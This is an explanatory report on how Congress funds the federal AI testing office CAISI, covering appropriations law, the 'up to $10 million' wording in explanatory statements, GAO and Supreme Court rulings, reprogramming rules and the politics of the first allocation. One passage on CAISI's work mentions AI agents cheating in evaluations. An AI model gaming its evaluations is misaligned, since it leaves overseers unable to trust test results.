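# Funding new federal AI safety bodies through congressional appropriations

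## How a federal AI office gets its existence and its money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the United States government's main office for testing advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it. The office is small, with an allocation of $10 million a year according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress has supplied that money since 2024 through its annual spending laws, but it has never passed a law establishing the office. A bill to do so had not passed as of late November 2026, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian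 newspaper Vedomosti.

Such an arrangement is legal. It is possible because American law separates permission to do something from the money to do it, and different congressional committees control each.

### Authority, money and staff

A federal office needs legal authority, money and staff. Congress must provide the authority, since an agency may perform only the functions that statutes give it, though a statute can be broad and need not name the office. Congress must also provide the money, because the Constitution bars any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. The executive branch hires and can reassign the staff, and it chooses their director. In the autumn of 2026, CAISI had an allocation but no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

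Congress creates and funds federal agencies through two kinds of law, authorizations and appropriations. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes an authorization as any statutory provision that defines the government's authority to act. An authorizing law can create an agency or program, set its duties and powers, and recommend how much Congress should spend on it, but it does not release any money. An appropriation lets an agency commit money from the Treasury for a stated purpose, usually for a single fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.

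In principle, Congress passes a law authorizing an office before it funds the office. The House wrote this requirement into its rules in 1837, after members complained that policy disputes were delaying spending bills, and the Senate followed in 1850. But this is only a rule of procedure, and Congress can set it aside. In the House, a member who thinks a spending bill funds something unauthorized can raise a point of order, a formal objection on which the chair rules. The bill's manager must then show that a law authorizes the item, or the item comes out. The House can waive the rule before debate starts. The Senate's version is narrower and mostly restricts amendments that individual senators offer on the floor.

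Once the bill becomes law, the objection no longer matters. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, holds that an appropriation without a prior authorization "in effect, carries its own authorization", and the agency may spend it. Congress can therefore fund an AI testing office without first passing a law to create it. Congress can also authorize a program and then appropriate less than the recommended sum, or nothing, which leaves the agency with legal duties but not enough money to perform them.

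### Who writes which law

NIST's authorizing committees are the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires NIST's director to keep both fully informed of the agency's activities. A bill establishing CAISI would normally start in these committees.

Neither committee can provide funding; only the Appropriations Committees can. There is one in each chamber, and its twelve subcommittees each draft one annual spending bill. NIST's money is in the Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies (CJS) bill. So when Maria Cantwell, then the chair of Senate Commerce, and three other senators wanted a first $10 million for the office, they had to ask the appropriators in writing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence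 Safety Institute*.

The CJS bill also pays for the FBI, the federal prisons, the Census Bureau and NASA. CAISI draws on a NIST account in the bill called Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), which mainly funds NIST's laboratories. The FY2026 amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) and, for CAISI, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

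| Level | FY2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole CJS act | $82.6 billion |
| Department of Commerce | $11.1 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion |
| STRS account | $1.25 billion |
| STRS account without earmarks (outside projects that legislators requested) | $843.9 million |
| CAISI | up to $10 million |

On these figures, CAISI's share of the act was about one dollar in every 8,000. Congress can approve, and presumably cut, a sum that small without a fight.

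### The budget year

Work on a spending bill starts long before the fiscal year. NIST sends a budget request to the Department of Commerce, which submits its own request to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. By law the president must send Congress the combined budget by the first Monday in February, though it sometimes arrives late, and each agency follows with a detailed justification. Congress does not have to follow the request. NIST officials Thomas Gates and Christopher Szakal told an audience in June 2026 that the administration had proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for FY2027 while cutting NIST's total laboratory funding to $729.2 million. CAISI could not spend the increase until Congress approved it.

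*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the usual next steps. The CJS subcommittee in each chamber studies the request, holds hearings and takes suggestions from other members. Its chair then drafts a bill, which the subcommittee debates and amends in a session called a markup, often in the spring. The full Appropriations Committee then holds its own markup. The resulting bill is mostly a series of paragraphs, roughly one for each account, with a lump sum and perhaps some conditions. The committee gives finer detail in an accompanying report, which is not law but which agencies tend to follow.

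The House majority usually sets the terms of floor debate in advance. A resolution from the Rules Committee provides an hour of general debate, lists the amendments that members may offer and allows about ten minutes for each. In the Senate, spending bills have no special privilege, and the majority leader controls most of the floor time. The two chambers then have to agree on a single text, and leaders often bundle several of the twelve bills at this stage. Both chambers have to pass the agreed text before it goes to the president for signature.

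The appropriations process rarely runs on schedule. President Trump signed the FY2026 CJS act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. At least some of the FY2027 bills have also run late. Senate appropriators released their Homeland Security proposal only on 12 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. To cover such gaps, Congress passes a continuing resolution (CR), a law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's funding level. Most CRs are interim measures, but some last the full year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* notes.

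This process gives CAISI an annual allocation, a sum for one office in one year's spending law, which lapses unless Congress renews it. By the time CAISI gets the allocation, the next budget round is well under way. In mid-2026, NIST was operating on its FY2026 money, waiting for Congress to act on FY2027, and preparing a request for FY2028.

### The office inside NIST

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that gave the Department of Commerce several tasks. Two days later, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (Sandle and Shepardson, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, 2023). The institute would support the department's work under the order, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models, according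 to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

NIST's existing powers comfortably covered an office that tests AI models and publishes methods, although the statute did not mention one. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress instructed NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, and allowed it to support measurement research, benchmarks and voluntary standards for safe and robust systems. In 2022 Congress also authorized it to set up testbeds.

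The statute's recommended funding for NIST's AI work ends with $93.7 million for FY2025. Under House practice, an expired authorization no longer counts, so later appropriations for this work may well be open to a point of order, even though NIST's duties have no expiry date. If so, the money can be challenged on these grounds only while the appropriations bill is on the floor.

An executive order is a weaker foundation than a statute. Under House precedents, it cannot authorize an appropriation unless its backers can trace it to a statute, and the next president can cancel it. Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI Safety Institute survived because NIST still had its statutory powers and its appropriation. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick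 announced that the institute would be renamed CAISI. Carvao (2025) described the announcement as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full order. The office's formal name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The year's budget papers and most discussion of its future in Congress still use the name CAISI.

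The office's functions have changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their models have capabilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, recently including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download and run. Its staff also work on measurement problems, such as AI agents cheating in evaluations, and help industry write voluntary standards.

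CAISI is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, and CAISI later announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Another developer could decline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the leading AI companies nor other federal officials have any legal duty to listen to the office.

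The Trump administration has so far kept testing voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), provides for a framework in which developers can offer the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. The government can compel companies in some ways, but not through CAISI. When the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models in 2026, CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. A House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced that November would require powerful models to undergo National Security Agency review before release.

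Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main bills to establish CAISI, told a House hearing that it was unhealthy "to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* likewise urges Congress to authorize such a body permanently. Still, Congress appropriated money within five months of the announcement at Bletchley Park but has passed no authorizing law in three years. CAISI has to keep skilled staff working on a technology that changes by the month, and its findings may be unwelcome to the companies it tests or the administration it works for. What does such a body gain and lose by depending on annual allocations?

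## The sentence that funds the office, and its legal force

Congress first funded the U.S. AI Safety Institute in March 2024, with one sentence in the nearly thousand-page explanatory statement for that year's spending law. In the statement, appropriators set out how they expected agencies to divide the money. Patty Murray, then chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, submitted it on 5 March, and President Biden signed the law four days later.

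Negotiators added the sentence at the end of the process because Commerce Secretary Raimondo did not announce the institute until November 2023. Senate appropriators had approved their CJS bill that July, and a House subcommittee finished its version the next day, according to James's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2024).

The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024). One sentence provides "no less than the fiscal year 2023 enacted level" for NIST's existing AI research and its new tasks under Executive Order 14110. The next creates the institute's allocation: "Within the funds provided, up to $10,000,000 is available" to establish it.

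### What the words give the office

"Within the funds provided" means that the institute got no new money. The appropriators had already set the total for NIST's STRS account, and the phrase allowed NIST to use part of that total for the institute. "Funds provided" may refer to the whole account or only to the AI money in the preceding sentence. Either way, NIST could have spent the $10 million on other work. On the narrower reading, the money came out of NIST's other AI work, which had just taken on the executive order's tasks with no more guaranteed funding than the year before.

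"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. NIST could have complied with the wording by spending $10 million on the institute, $4 million, or nothing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains such phrases in its manual *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law*, which budget lawyers call the Red Book. When a statute provides "not to exceed" a sum for a purpose, the agency may spend less on it and use the rest for the account's other purposes. "Not less than" reserves a minimum that the agency cannot spend on anything else.

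Murray's statement includes both kinds of phrase. In the Commerce Department section, the national rural export center was guaranteed "no less than $1,500,000", while NIST's forensic science committees got up to $3.5 million. The appropriators also chose their verbs with some care. They directed NIST to test age-verification technology and to send them a five-year plan for synthetic biology within 180 days, and they encouraged it to keep supporting timber construction. For the AI institute, they only made money available, without setting a deadline or asking for a report.

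People often leave out the "up to" when they describe the funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, for example, reported in July 2026 that CAISI had received $10 million for the year. The omission does little harm while NIST's leaders want to spend the full amount, but it matters once they would rather spend the money elsewhere, because "up to" sets no minimum.

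The FY2026 wording is more favorable to NIST's AI work but hardly more so to CAISI, whose ceiling is the same as two years earlier. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the wording as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand those efforts through CAISI. The floor is now a dollar figure, and the purpose has changed from establishing an institute to research, standards and testing.

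If CAISI's money counts toward the $55 million, as the passage seems to imply, the office can receive at most 18 percent of the guaranteed sum. NIST could then satisfy both phrases by spending anywhere from nothing to $10 million on CAISI and the rest of the $55 million on other AI work. The minimum therefore protects AI research at NIST in general, but not the group that tests frontier models.

### What the office competes with

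The STRS account held $1,080 million in FY2024, including $222.841 million for earmarks. That left about $857.2 million for NIST's own programs, of which the institute's $10 million was about 1.2 percent.

The year before, in FY2023, the account held $953 million, including about $62.5 million in earmarks, so NIST had about $890.5 million for its own programs. The FY2026 figures in the table come from the text of that year's act, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

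| | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS account | $953.0 million | $1,080.0 million | $1,249.2 million |
| Earmarks for outside projects | $62.5 million | $222.8 million | $405.3 million |
| Left for NIST's own programs | $890.5 million | $857.2 million | $843.9 million |
| Ceiling for the AI office | none | $10 million | $10 million |
| Ceiling as a share of NIST's own programs | none | 1.2% | 1.2% |

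Between FY2023 and FY2024 the account grew by 13 percent, but earmarks more than tripled, and the money for NIST's own programs fell by about $33 million, or nearly 4 percent. If the institute got its full $10 million, NIST's other programs had about $43 million less than the year before. Federal pay also rose by an average of 5.2 percent in January 2024, and laboratories spend much of their money on staff.

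The institute competed for this money with older NIST programs, including those on cryptography, software vulnerabilities, forensic science and wildfires, and with NIST's neutron research center. Unless the statement specified otherwise, the appropriators funded the programs in the earlier Senate report at "up to" their FY2023 levels, so many of these, like the institute, had a maximum but no minimum. But they already had staff and laboratories, and a manager could protect them by building up the new office slowly.

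By FY2026, earmarks took up nearly a third of the STRS account and totaled about 40 times CAISI's funding ceiling. Congress had raised the account by $169 million since FY2024, but the part NIST could direct to its own work had shrunk by another $13 million. An increase in the account therefore does not show that more money is available for CAISI.

### Why it matters that the sentence is not in the statute

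The FY2024 act does not mention the institute. Congress appropriated a lump sum for NIST's "necessary expenses" and discussed the institute in the explanatory statement instead. It did the same in FY2026. The NIST paragraphs of that year's act limit spending on official receptions to $5,000 and let NIST provide local transport for summer students, but they do not mention CAISI.

GAO settled the main legal question in 1975, when it ruled that if Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting it in the statute, the agency is legally free to divide the money, whatever the committee reports recommend. House and Senate negotiators had written in a report on the FY1975 defense appropriation that the Navy should adapt the Air Force's new fighter for use on carriers, but the Navy chose a different design. LTV Aerospace, which had worked on a carrier version of the Air Force plane, protested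 that the Navy had defied Congress. GAO ruled for the Navy but warned that an agency that ignores such recommendations puts its relations with Congress at risk.

GAO applied the same rule to sums of money the next year. The Navy had an appropriation for a class of nuclear-powered frigates, and the committee reports divided it between two ships. *Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* (GAO, 1976) found that this division was "not legally binding" because Congress had not put it in the act. In a letter about the B-1 bomber, GAO likewise advised that constraints in committee reports "have no legal effect" unless they appear in the statutes.

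The Supreme Court adopted this principle in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), a case whose facts uncomfortably resemble CAISI's position. The Indian Health Service had run a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. No statute named the program. The agency paid for it from a lump-sum appropriation and described it to the appropriations committees, which mentioned it in their reports. In 1985 the agency stopped the program's clinical services to move the staff into a nationwide effort, and a group of the children sued.

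The Court ruled unanimously for the agency. The justices held that dividing a lump sum requires an agency to weigh its priorities and resources, and that courts have no standard for reviewing the result under ordinary administrative law. They left the families' constitutional claims for the lower courts. They also qualified the ruling in two ways that apply to any program of this kind. Congress can always restrict the agency by statute, and an agency that disregards what Congress expects may face political consequences.

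On this reasoning, nobody could sue to make NIST spend $10 million on CAISI simply because the explanatory statement mentions that sum. The sum would not be legally binding as a ceiling either. In June 2026 NIST officials gave CAISI's current funding as $11 million, $1 million over the ceiling. The difference may only be a matter of accounting, but even a real overrun would not by itself break the law.

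Spending acts contain a clause that makes the explanatory statement an authoritative record of what Congress intended, without turning each sentence of it into law. Section 4 of the FY2024 act gives Murray's statement the same effect on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". A conference committee is a temporary panel of members from both chambers who reconcile their two versions of a bill and publish a statement explaining the result. Congressional leaders now often negotiate spending bills without one, and section 4 gives their substitute document the same standing. But GAO found in the LTV case that an instruction from a conference committee did not bind the Navy.

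Congress can make parts of an explanatory statement binding, and in FY2026 it did so repeatedly. The act appropriates $400 million for economic development assistance "for the purposes and in the amounts specified in the table" in the statement. It does the same with about $4.9 billion for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It also requires NIST to fund each listed outside project at the listed amount, and bars NIST from using that money for anything else. The $405.3 million in earmarks therefore has the force of law, while CAISI's allocation, in the same account, appears only in a sentence of the statement's narrative text.

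Congress could oblige NIST to reserve a fixed sum for CAISI by adding a phrase to the STRS paragraph, and it would not need to pass an authorizing law first. The next paragraph of NIST's section in the FY2026 act contains such a phrase. There, Congress appropriated $212 million for industrial technology services, "of which $175,000,000 shall be for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership", a network of centers that advise small manufacturers.

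### What the reprogramming rules add

Section 505 of the CJS act does give committee instructions some statutory support. It regulates reprogramming, which means moving money from one purpose to another within the same account. Under the FY2024 version, an agency must notify both Appropriations Committees 15 days before it uses a reprogramming to create or eliminate a program, to reorganize or rename an office, or to cut a program's funding or staff by 10 percent. It must also give notice before adding $500,000 or 10 percent to a program, whichever is less. The section applies to money left over from earlier years as well, which matters at NIST because the STRS appropriation has no expiry date.

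These thresholds are low for an office of CAISI's size. If NIST planned $10 million for CAISI, it would have to give notice before taking $1 million away or adding more than $500,000. Closing the office through a reprogramming would also require notice.

In the explanatory statement, the appropriators asked for approval as well as notice, writing that any program the statement cites "shall not be subject to reductions or reprogramming without prior approval of the Committees". If the two committees disagree about a request and the agency cannot reconcile them, the request counts as unapproved. The appropriators also asked agencies to send no reprogramming notices after 1 July except in extraordinary circumstances, and to give 30 days' warning of layoffs. They lengthened that warning to 45 days for FY2026, according to Federal Budget IQ.

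The legal basis for requiring approval is weak. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision without passing a new statute. By the same logic, two committees cannot veto an agency's use of money that Congress has already appropriated. Presidents of both parties have therefore treated requirements for committee approval as requirements for notice. An agency can lawfully notify the committees, wait 15 days and go ahead over their objections.

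CAISI's wording also makes a rule against reductions hard to apply, because "up to $10,000,000" sets no baseline. If NIST planned from the start to spend $6 million on the office, it could argue that it had reduced nothing. A more useful baseline is the spend plan, in which the agency tells Congress how it will divide its money. Section 528 of the FY2024 act required Commerce to send the committees a plan within 45 days of enactment, by 23 April 2024. If such a plan gives CAISI its own line, the committees can hold NIST to that figure, but a single total for NIST's AI work would help them much less.

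For a long time the lack of legal force made little practical difference. Agencies return to the same committees every year, and appropriators who feel ignored can cut an agency's budget or write next year's instructions into the statute. An office director has good reason not to risk that over a few million dollars.

That deference has weakened. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that report language was often sufficient under past administrations, but that the Trump administration frequently ignored it during FY2026. The center is a left-leaning research group that firmly opposes the administration's budget policy, so its account is partisan. But like GAO and the Supreme Court, it advises Congress to put the instructions it cares about in the statute. Congress has not done so with its instructions for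 CAISI's money.

### How Congress can fund an office that no statute names

NIST may spend the STRS appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. "Necessary expenses" is a broad purpose, and the Red Book sets out three conditions for an expense to qualify. The expense must contribute reasonably directly to the purpose of the appropriation or to a function the agency is authorized to perform. No law may prohibit it, and it must not fall under another, more specific appropriation.

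An office that tests AI models meets these conditions easily. Besides the AI provisions that Congress added in 2021 and 2022, NIST's basic statute lets it develop measurement methods and help industry use them. The list of permitted activities ends with a catch-all for similar work that the director considers appropriate. No law forbids NIST from grouping some of this work in a named office.

Under the same test, a lump sum can pay for more testers, larger computers or new voluntary guidelines, because NIST already has authority for them. It could not pay for an office that licensed AI models or ordered companies to withdraw them, because NIST has no such powers and a larger appropriation for its necessary expenses would not confer them.

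The remaining obstacle is the rule in each chamber against unauthorized appropriations. The House version, clause 2 of Rule XXI, makes an exception for public works already in progress. It also bars provisions that change existing law, so appropriators are not supposed to use a spending bill to give an office new duties.

The sentence that funds CAISI avoids the House rule because it is in the explanatory statement, and a member can raise a point of order only against the text of a bill or an amendment. The bill's text provides money for NIST as a whole, and Congress authorized funding for NIST's laboratories through FY2027 in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. To object to CAISI, a member would have to object to the entire STRS account, which few would want to do.

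Appropriators can leave the allocation in the explanatory statement, which protects it from a point of order but lets NIST depart from it. If they move it into the bill, it binds NIST, but a single member can then challenge it on the House floor. The bill's manager could defend it by citing NIST's general powers and might well succeed, although an opponent would certainly bring up the expired funding authorization for AI.

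The House seldom lets such challenges reach a final spending bill, which reduces the danger. In March 2024 it took up the six-bill package under suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and sets aside all points of order. In January 2026 it considered the next full CJS act under a special resolution from the Rules Committee, a type of resolution that normally waives points of order against the text in advance. The House then passed the bill 397 to 28.

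The Senate's Rule XVI is even more permissive. It restricts amendments that add new items or increase the amounts in a spending bill, but it exempts amendments from the Appropriations Committee or the relevant authorizing committee, as well as those that carry out an existing law or follow a formal budget request. A senator who wanted to write CAISI's allocation into the bill could therefore ask the Appropriations Committee to offer the amendment. Senators can also waive the rule by unanimous consent.

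Congress sets these rules aside on a large scale. In August 2026, the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before FY2026 began. Congress still provided $494 billion for FY2026 in connection with 512 of them. Two years earlier, the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* counted 1,264 expired authorizations, with $516 billion tied to 491 of them. The number of expired authorizations grew by about 14 percent between the two reports, while the money associated with them changed little.

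In these totals, the Congressional Budget Office counts only authorizations of appropriations that had an end date. Many of the programs behind them have lost Congress's advice about how much to spend but still have permanent statutes that establish them and set their duties. CAISI has never had such a statute. The totals are therefore good evidence that the lack of a current authorization rarely stops Congress from providing money, but much weaker evidence that an office can safely do without an establishing law.

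## What the Senate majority leader can do, and the first $10 million

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was Senate majority leader from 2021 until January 2025, took public credit for the institute's first allocation. "I fought for this funding," he said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. A majority leader can help a new office get money, but does not draft the spending bills and usually deals with sums much larger than $10 million.

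The majority party's senators elect the leader to run their business on the floor. The Constitution does not mention the job, and most of its power comes from custom. The most useful custom is that the presiding officer calls on the majority leader before any other senator, so the leader can be the first to propose a bill for debate or an amendment to it.

### The leader's influence over spending

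The leader can influence spending before the appropriators write their final bills by helping to set the topline, the total that they will divide among the twelve bills. On 7 January 2024, Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced a topline for FY2024. Johnson's office put the total at $1.59 trillion, with $704 billion for non-defense programs, according to Axios' *Congress strikes 10th-hour deal on 2024 spending* (2024). Schumer and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, put it at $1.66 trillion, with $772.7 billion for non-defense programs. The $69 billion difference came from a side agreement that President Biden and the previous speaker, Kevin McCarthy, had made in 2023.

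Schumer told the Senate that the deal "clears the path for appropriators" to start drafting, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Bipartisan Topline Appropriations Agreement* (2024). His room to bargain was limited because the law that ended the 2023 debt-ceiling dispute had already capped spending for two years. He presented the $772.7 billion as a figure he had defended rather than increased.

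The institute's $10 million was about one dollar in every 77,000 of that non-defense total. A leader who wins a higher topline makes room for small programs without choosing among them, while a tight topline can hurt programs the leader supports. Funding for NIST's own programs fell that year. In FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*, a Democratic aide on the House Science Committee said Congress had never cut that funding before, and a Republican Senate aide replied that it was still higher than in FY2022.

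The leader also decides when a spending bill reaches the Senate floor and which other bills go with it. To bring up a contested bill, the leader usually files for cloture, a vote to end debate that needs 60 of the 100 senators. On 3 December 2026 John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who succeeded Schumer, filed for cloture on a shell bill, a placeholder whose text senators would later replace. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that Thune wanted to use it for a continuing resolution and perhaps also the annual defense policy bill and a long-delayed farm bill. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Filing early let Thune start the Senate's required waiting periods while negotiators were still writing the legislation.

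Late in the negotiations, leaders settle disputes that the appropriators could not resolve and choose which unrelated bills to attach to the spending package. If a leader attached a bill authorizing an office that has no statute of its own, that bill would avoid a separate floor fight.

The leader can also tell the appropriations chairs what matters to the party, and they have good reason to listen because the committee depends on the leader for floor time. Outsiders can rarely trace this influence, since much of it happens in private. Schumer said he had spoken with Patty Murray, the Appropriations chair, the day before his January speech, but he mentioned only their wish to finish the bills quickly.

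### Who can stop the leader

The chair and the senior minority member of each appropriations subcommittee negotiate its bill, and they guard that role. When the FY2024 package reached the Senate, Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the full committee, thanked the six Republican subcommittee leaders for assembling it, according to the Congressional Record's *Government Funding* (2024). They included Jerry Moran of Kansas, whose subcommittee funds NIST.

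The House has to pass the same text. Johnson brought up the March 2024 package under suspension of the rules, which requires two-thirds of the votes. Congressional Progressive Caucus Center's *What You Need to Know about FY2024 Appropriations* (2024) calculated that the bill would need 290 votes if every member voted, including at least 71 from Democrats even if all 219 Republicans supported it. Many Republicans habitually oppose spending bills, so the bill needed more Democratic votes than that. The final text therefore had to satisfy a large share of both parties in a chamber where Schumer had no authority.

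The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A president has to accept or reject a spending bill as a whole. This protects small items, since few presidents would reject the entire CJS bill over $10 million for AI testing.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold gives the minority a large say. In January 2026 the House sent the Senate a package of six spending bills. After federal immigration agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis, Senate Democrats refused to fund the Department of Homeland Security without new restrictions on the agents. Thune had to remove the department's full-year bill, and the Senate passed the rest 71 to 29, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes spending package with Homeland Security punt* (2026).

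A single senator can also cause delays. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, held up the same package for about a day, until Senate leaders promised him votes on two unrelated bills. The website Legislative Procedure argues that getting a minibus, a package of a few spending bills, through the Senate often depends more on unanimous consent than on majority power. Leaders can get that consent by offering floor time, as they did with Graham, but floor time is limited.

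### What researchers have found about spending packages

In *Too Weak to Govern* (2014), the political scientist Peter Hanson argues that when a leader bundles several bills and rushes them through before a deadline, it is usually a sign of weakness, though it can look like strength. He studied regular appropriations bills from 1975 to 2012 and found that Senate majorities tended to give up on passing them one by one when the majority was small, divided and ideologically far from the minority.

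*Restoring regular order in congressional appropriations* (Hanson 2015) reports that over those years the House voted individually on 88 percent of the regular spending bills, but the Senate on only 74 percent. Congress enacted 61 percent of the bills as separate laws and funded the rest through combined packages or year-long continuing resolutions. By 2015 it was passing almost all of these bills in packages.

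Hanson blames the Senate's rules for most of this. Senators can debate almost without limit unless 60 of them vote to stop, and they can offer amendments on nearly any subject, which the minority uses to force embarrassing votes. In the late 1970s a Democratic leader could get from 51 votes to 60 by winning over senators with fairly similar views, but by 2011 the 51st and 60th senators were very far apart ideologically. Leaders responded by keeping individual bills off the floor and presenting one large package near a deadline. A package gives more members something they want and leaves less time for amendments.

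Hanson mainly studied how bills pass, so his data show little about who chooses the items inside them. Reynolds and Hanson looked at this more directly in *Just How Unorthodox?* (2023). In spring 2019 they interviewed ten people who had worked on spending packages, including leadership aides, committee staff and Tom Cole, who now chairs the House Appropriations Committee. The interviewees described party leaders as traffic cops and problem solvers who left most spending decisions to the committees.

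A former Republican leadership aide in the Senate estimated that the appropriations clerks, the senior committee staff who draft the bills, settled about 90 percent of the issues. Perhaps 5 percent went to the committees' staff directors and 2 percent to the party leaders. These were one person's impressions of Congress before 2019, but a former appropriations aide similarly recalled leaders asking the committees which issues they had been unable to resolve. The leaders dealt with overall spending levels and difficult policy conditions. They usually lacked the expertise to decide smaller items, and committee members resisted when leaders tried.

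On unrelated bills, leaders had the final say on what went into a package but seldom added anything that the relevant authorizing committee had not approved. Senior members of both parties in both chambers also had to agree. According to one Senate leadership aide, a proposal did best if its supporters had worked with the subcommittee chairs for months and built a bipartisan coalition.

Other observers give leaders a larger role. According to an attorney analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026) in July 2026, leaders and key senators increasingly work out hard compromises in advance so that packages can get 60 votes. LegBranch's *Members of Congress have lost control over spending* cites the political scientists Jim Curry and Frances Lee, who argue that party leaders are often the only people willing to take the blame for painful decisions. Both accounts could be right about hard choices,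 but a $10 million allocation with supporters in both parties was an easy one, and the interview evidence suggests that the subcommittees and their staff would normally have handled it.

### How the institute got its first $10 million

On 5 January 2024, four senators asked for the money in a letter to Jeanne Shaheen, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the CJS subcommittee, and Moran, its senior Republican, with copies to Murray and Collins. The four were Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington. The letter refers to the November summit at Bletchley Park as taking place "last month", so the senators' offices probably drafted it in December (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024).

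The senators asked for $10 million, which they said NIST would use to hire experts in evaluating AI capabilities and in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST would also set up a joint research center and support a consortium of outside organizations working with the institute. The senators called the institute "cost-effective" and presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, an argument that could appeal to both parties.

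Senators Cantwell, Rounds, Heinrich and Young signed the letter. *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the law firm Akin, mistakenly names Schumer instead of Cantwell, perhaps because he, Rounds, Heinrich and Young made up the Senate's bipartisan working group on AI.

The topline agreement came on 28 February, two days after the letter. The four party leaders and the four most senior appropriators announced that negotiators had agreed on six bills, including CJS, and proposed a short continuing resolution to give the committees time to finish the text (Senate Republican Leader, *Joint Statement on FY24 Appropriations Agreement*, 2024). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2024) published the six bills on 3 March. Murray's explanatory statement, with the sentence about the institute, appeared in the Congressional Record on 5 March.

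The House passed the package on 6 March by 339 votes to 85. The Senate then passed it by 75 to 22, and Biden signed it on 9 March, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *President Signs Spending Package, Averts Partial Government Shutdown*.

By then politicians had started to claim credit. VentureBeat's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* (2024) reported Schumer's announcement on 7 March. On the same day, Young's office published a statement from the four signatories under the headline *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee issued a nearly identical release with her name in the headline instead of Young's. Only Schumer's version kept the words "up to" before the $10 million.

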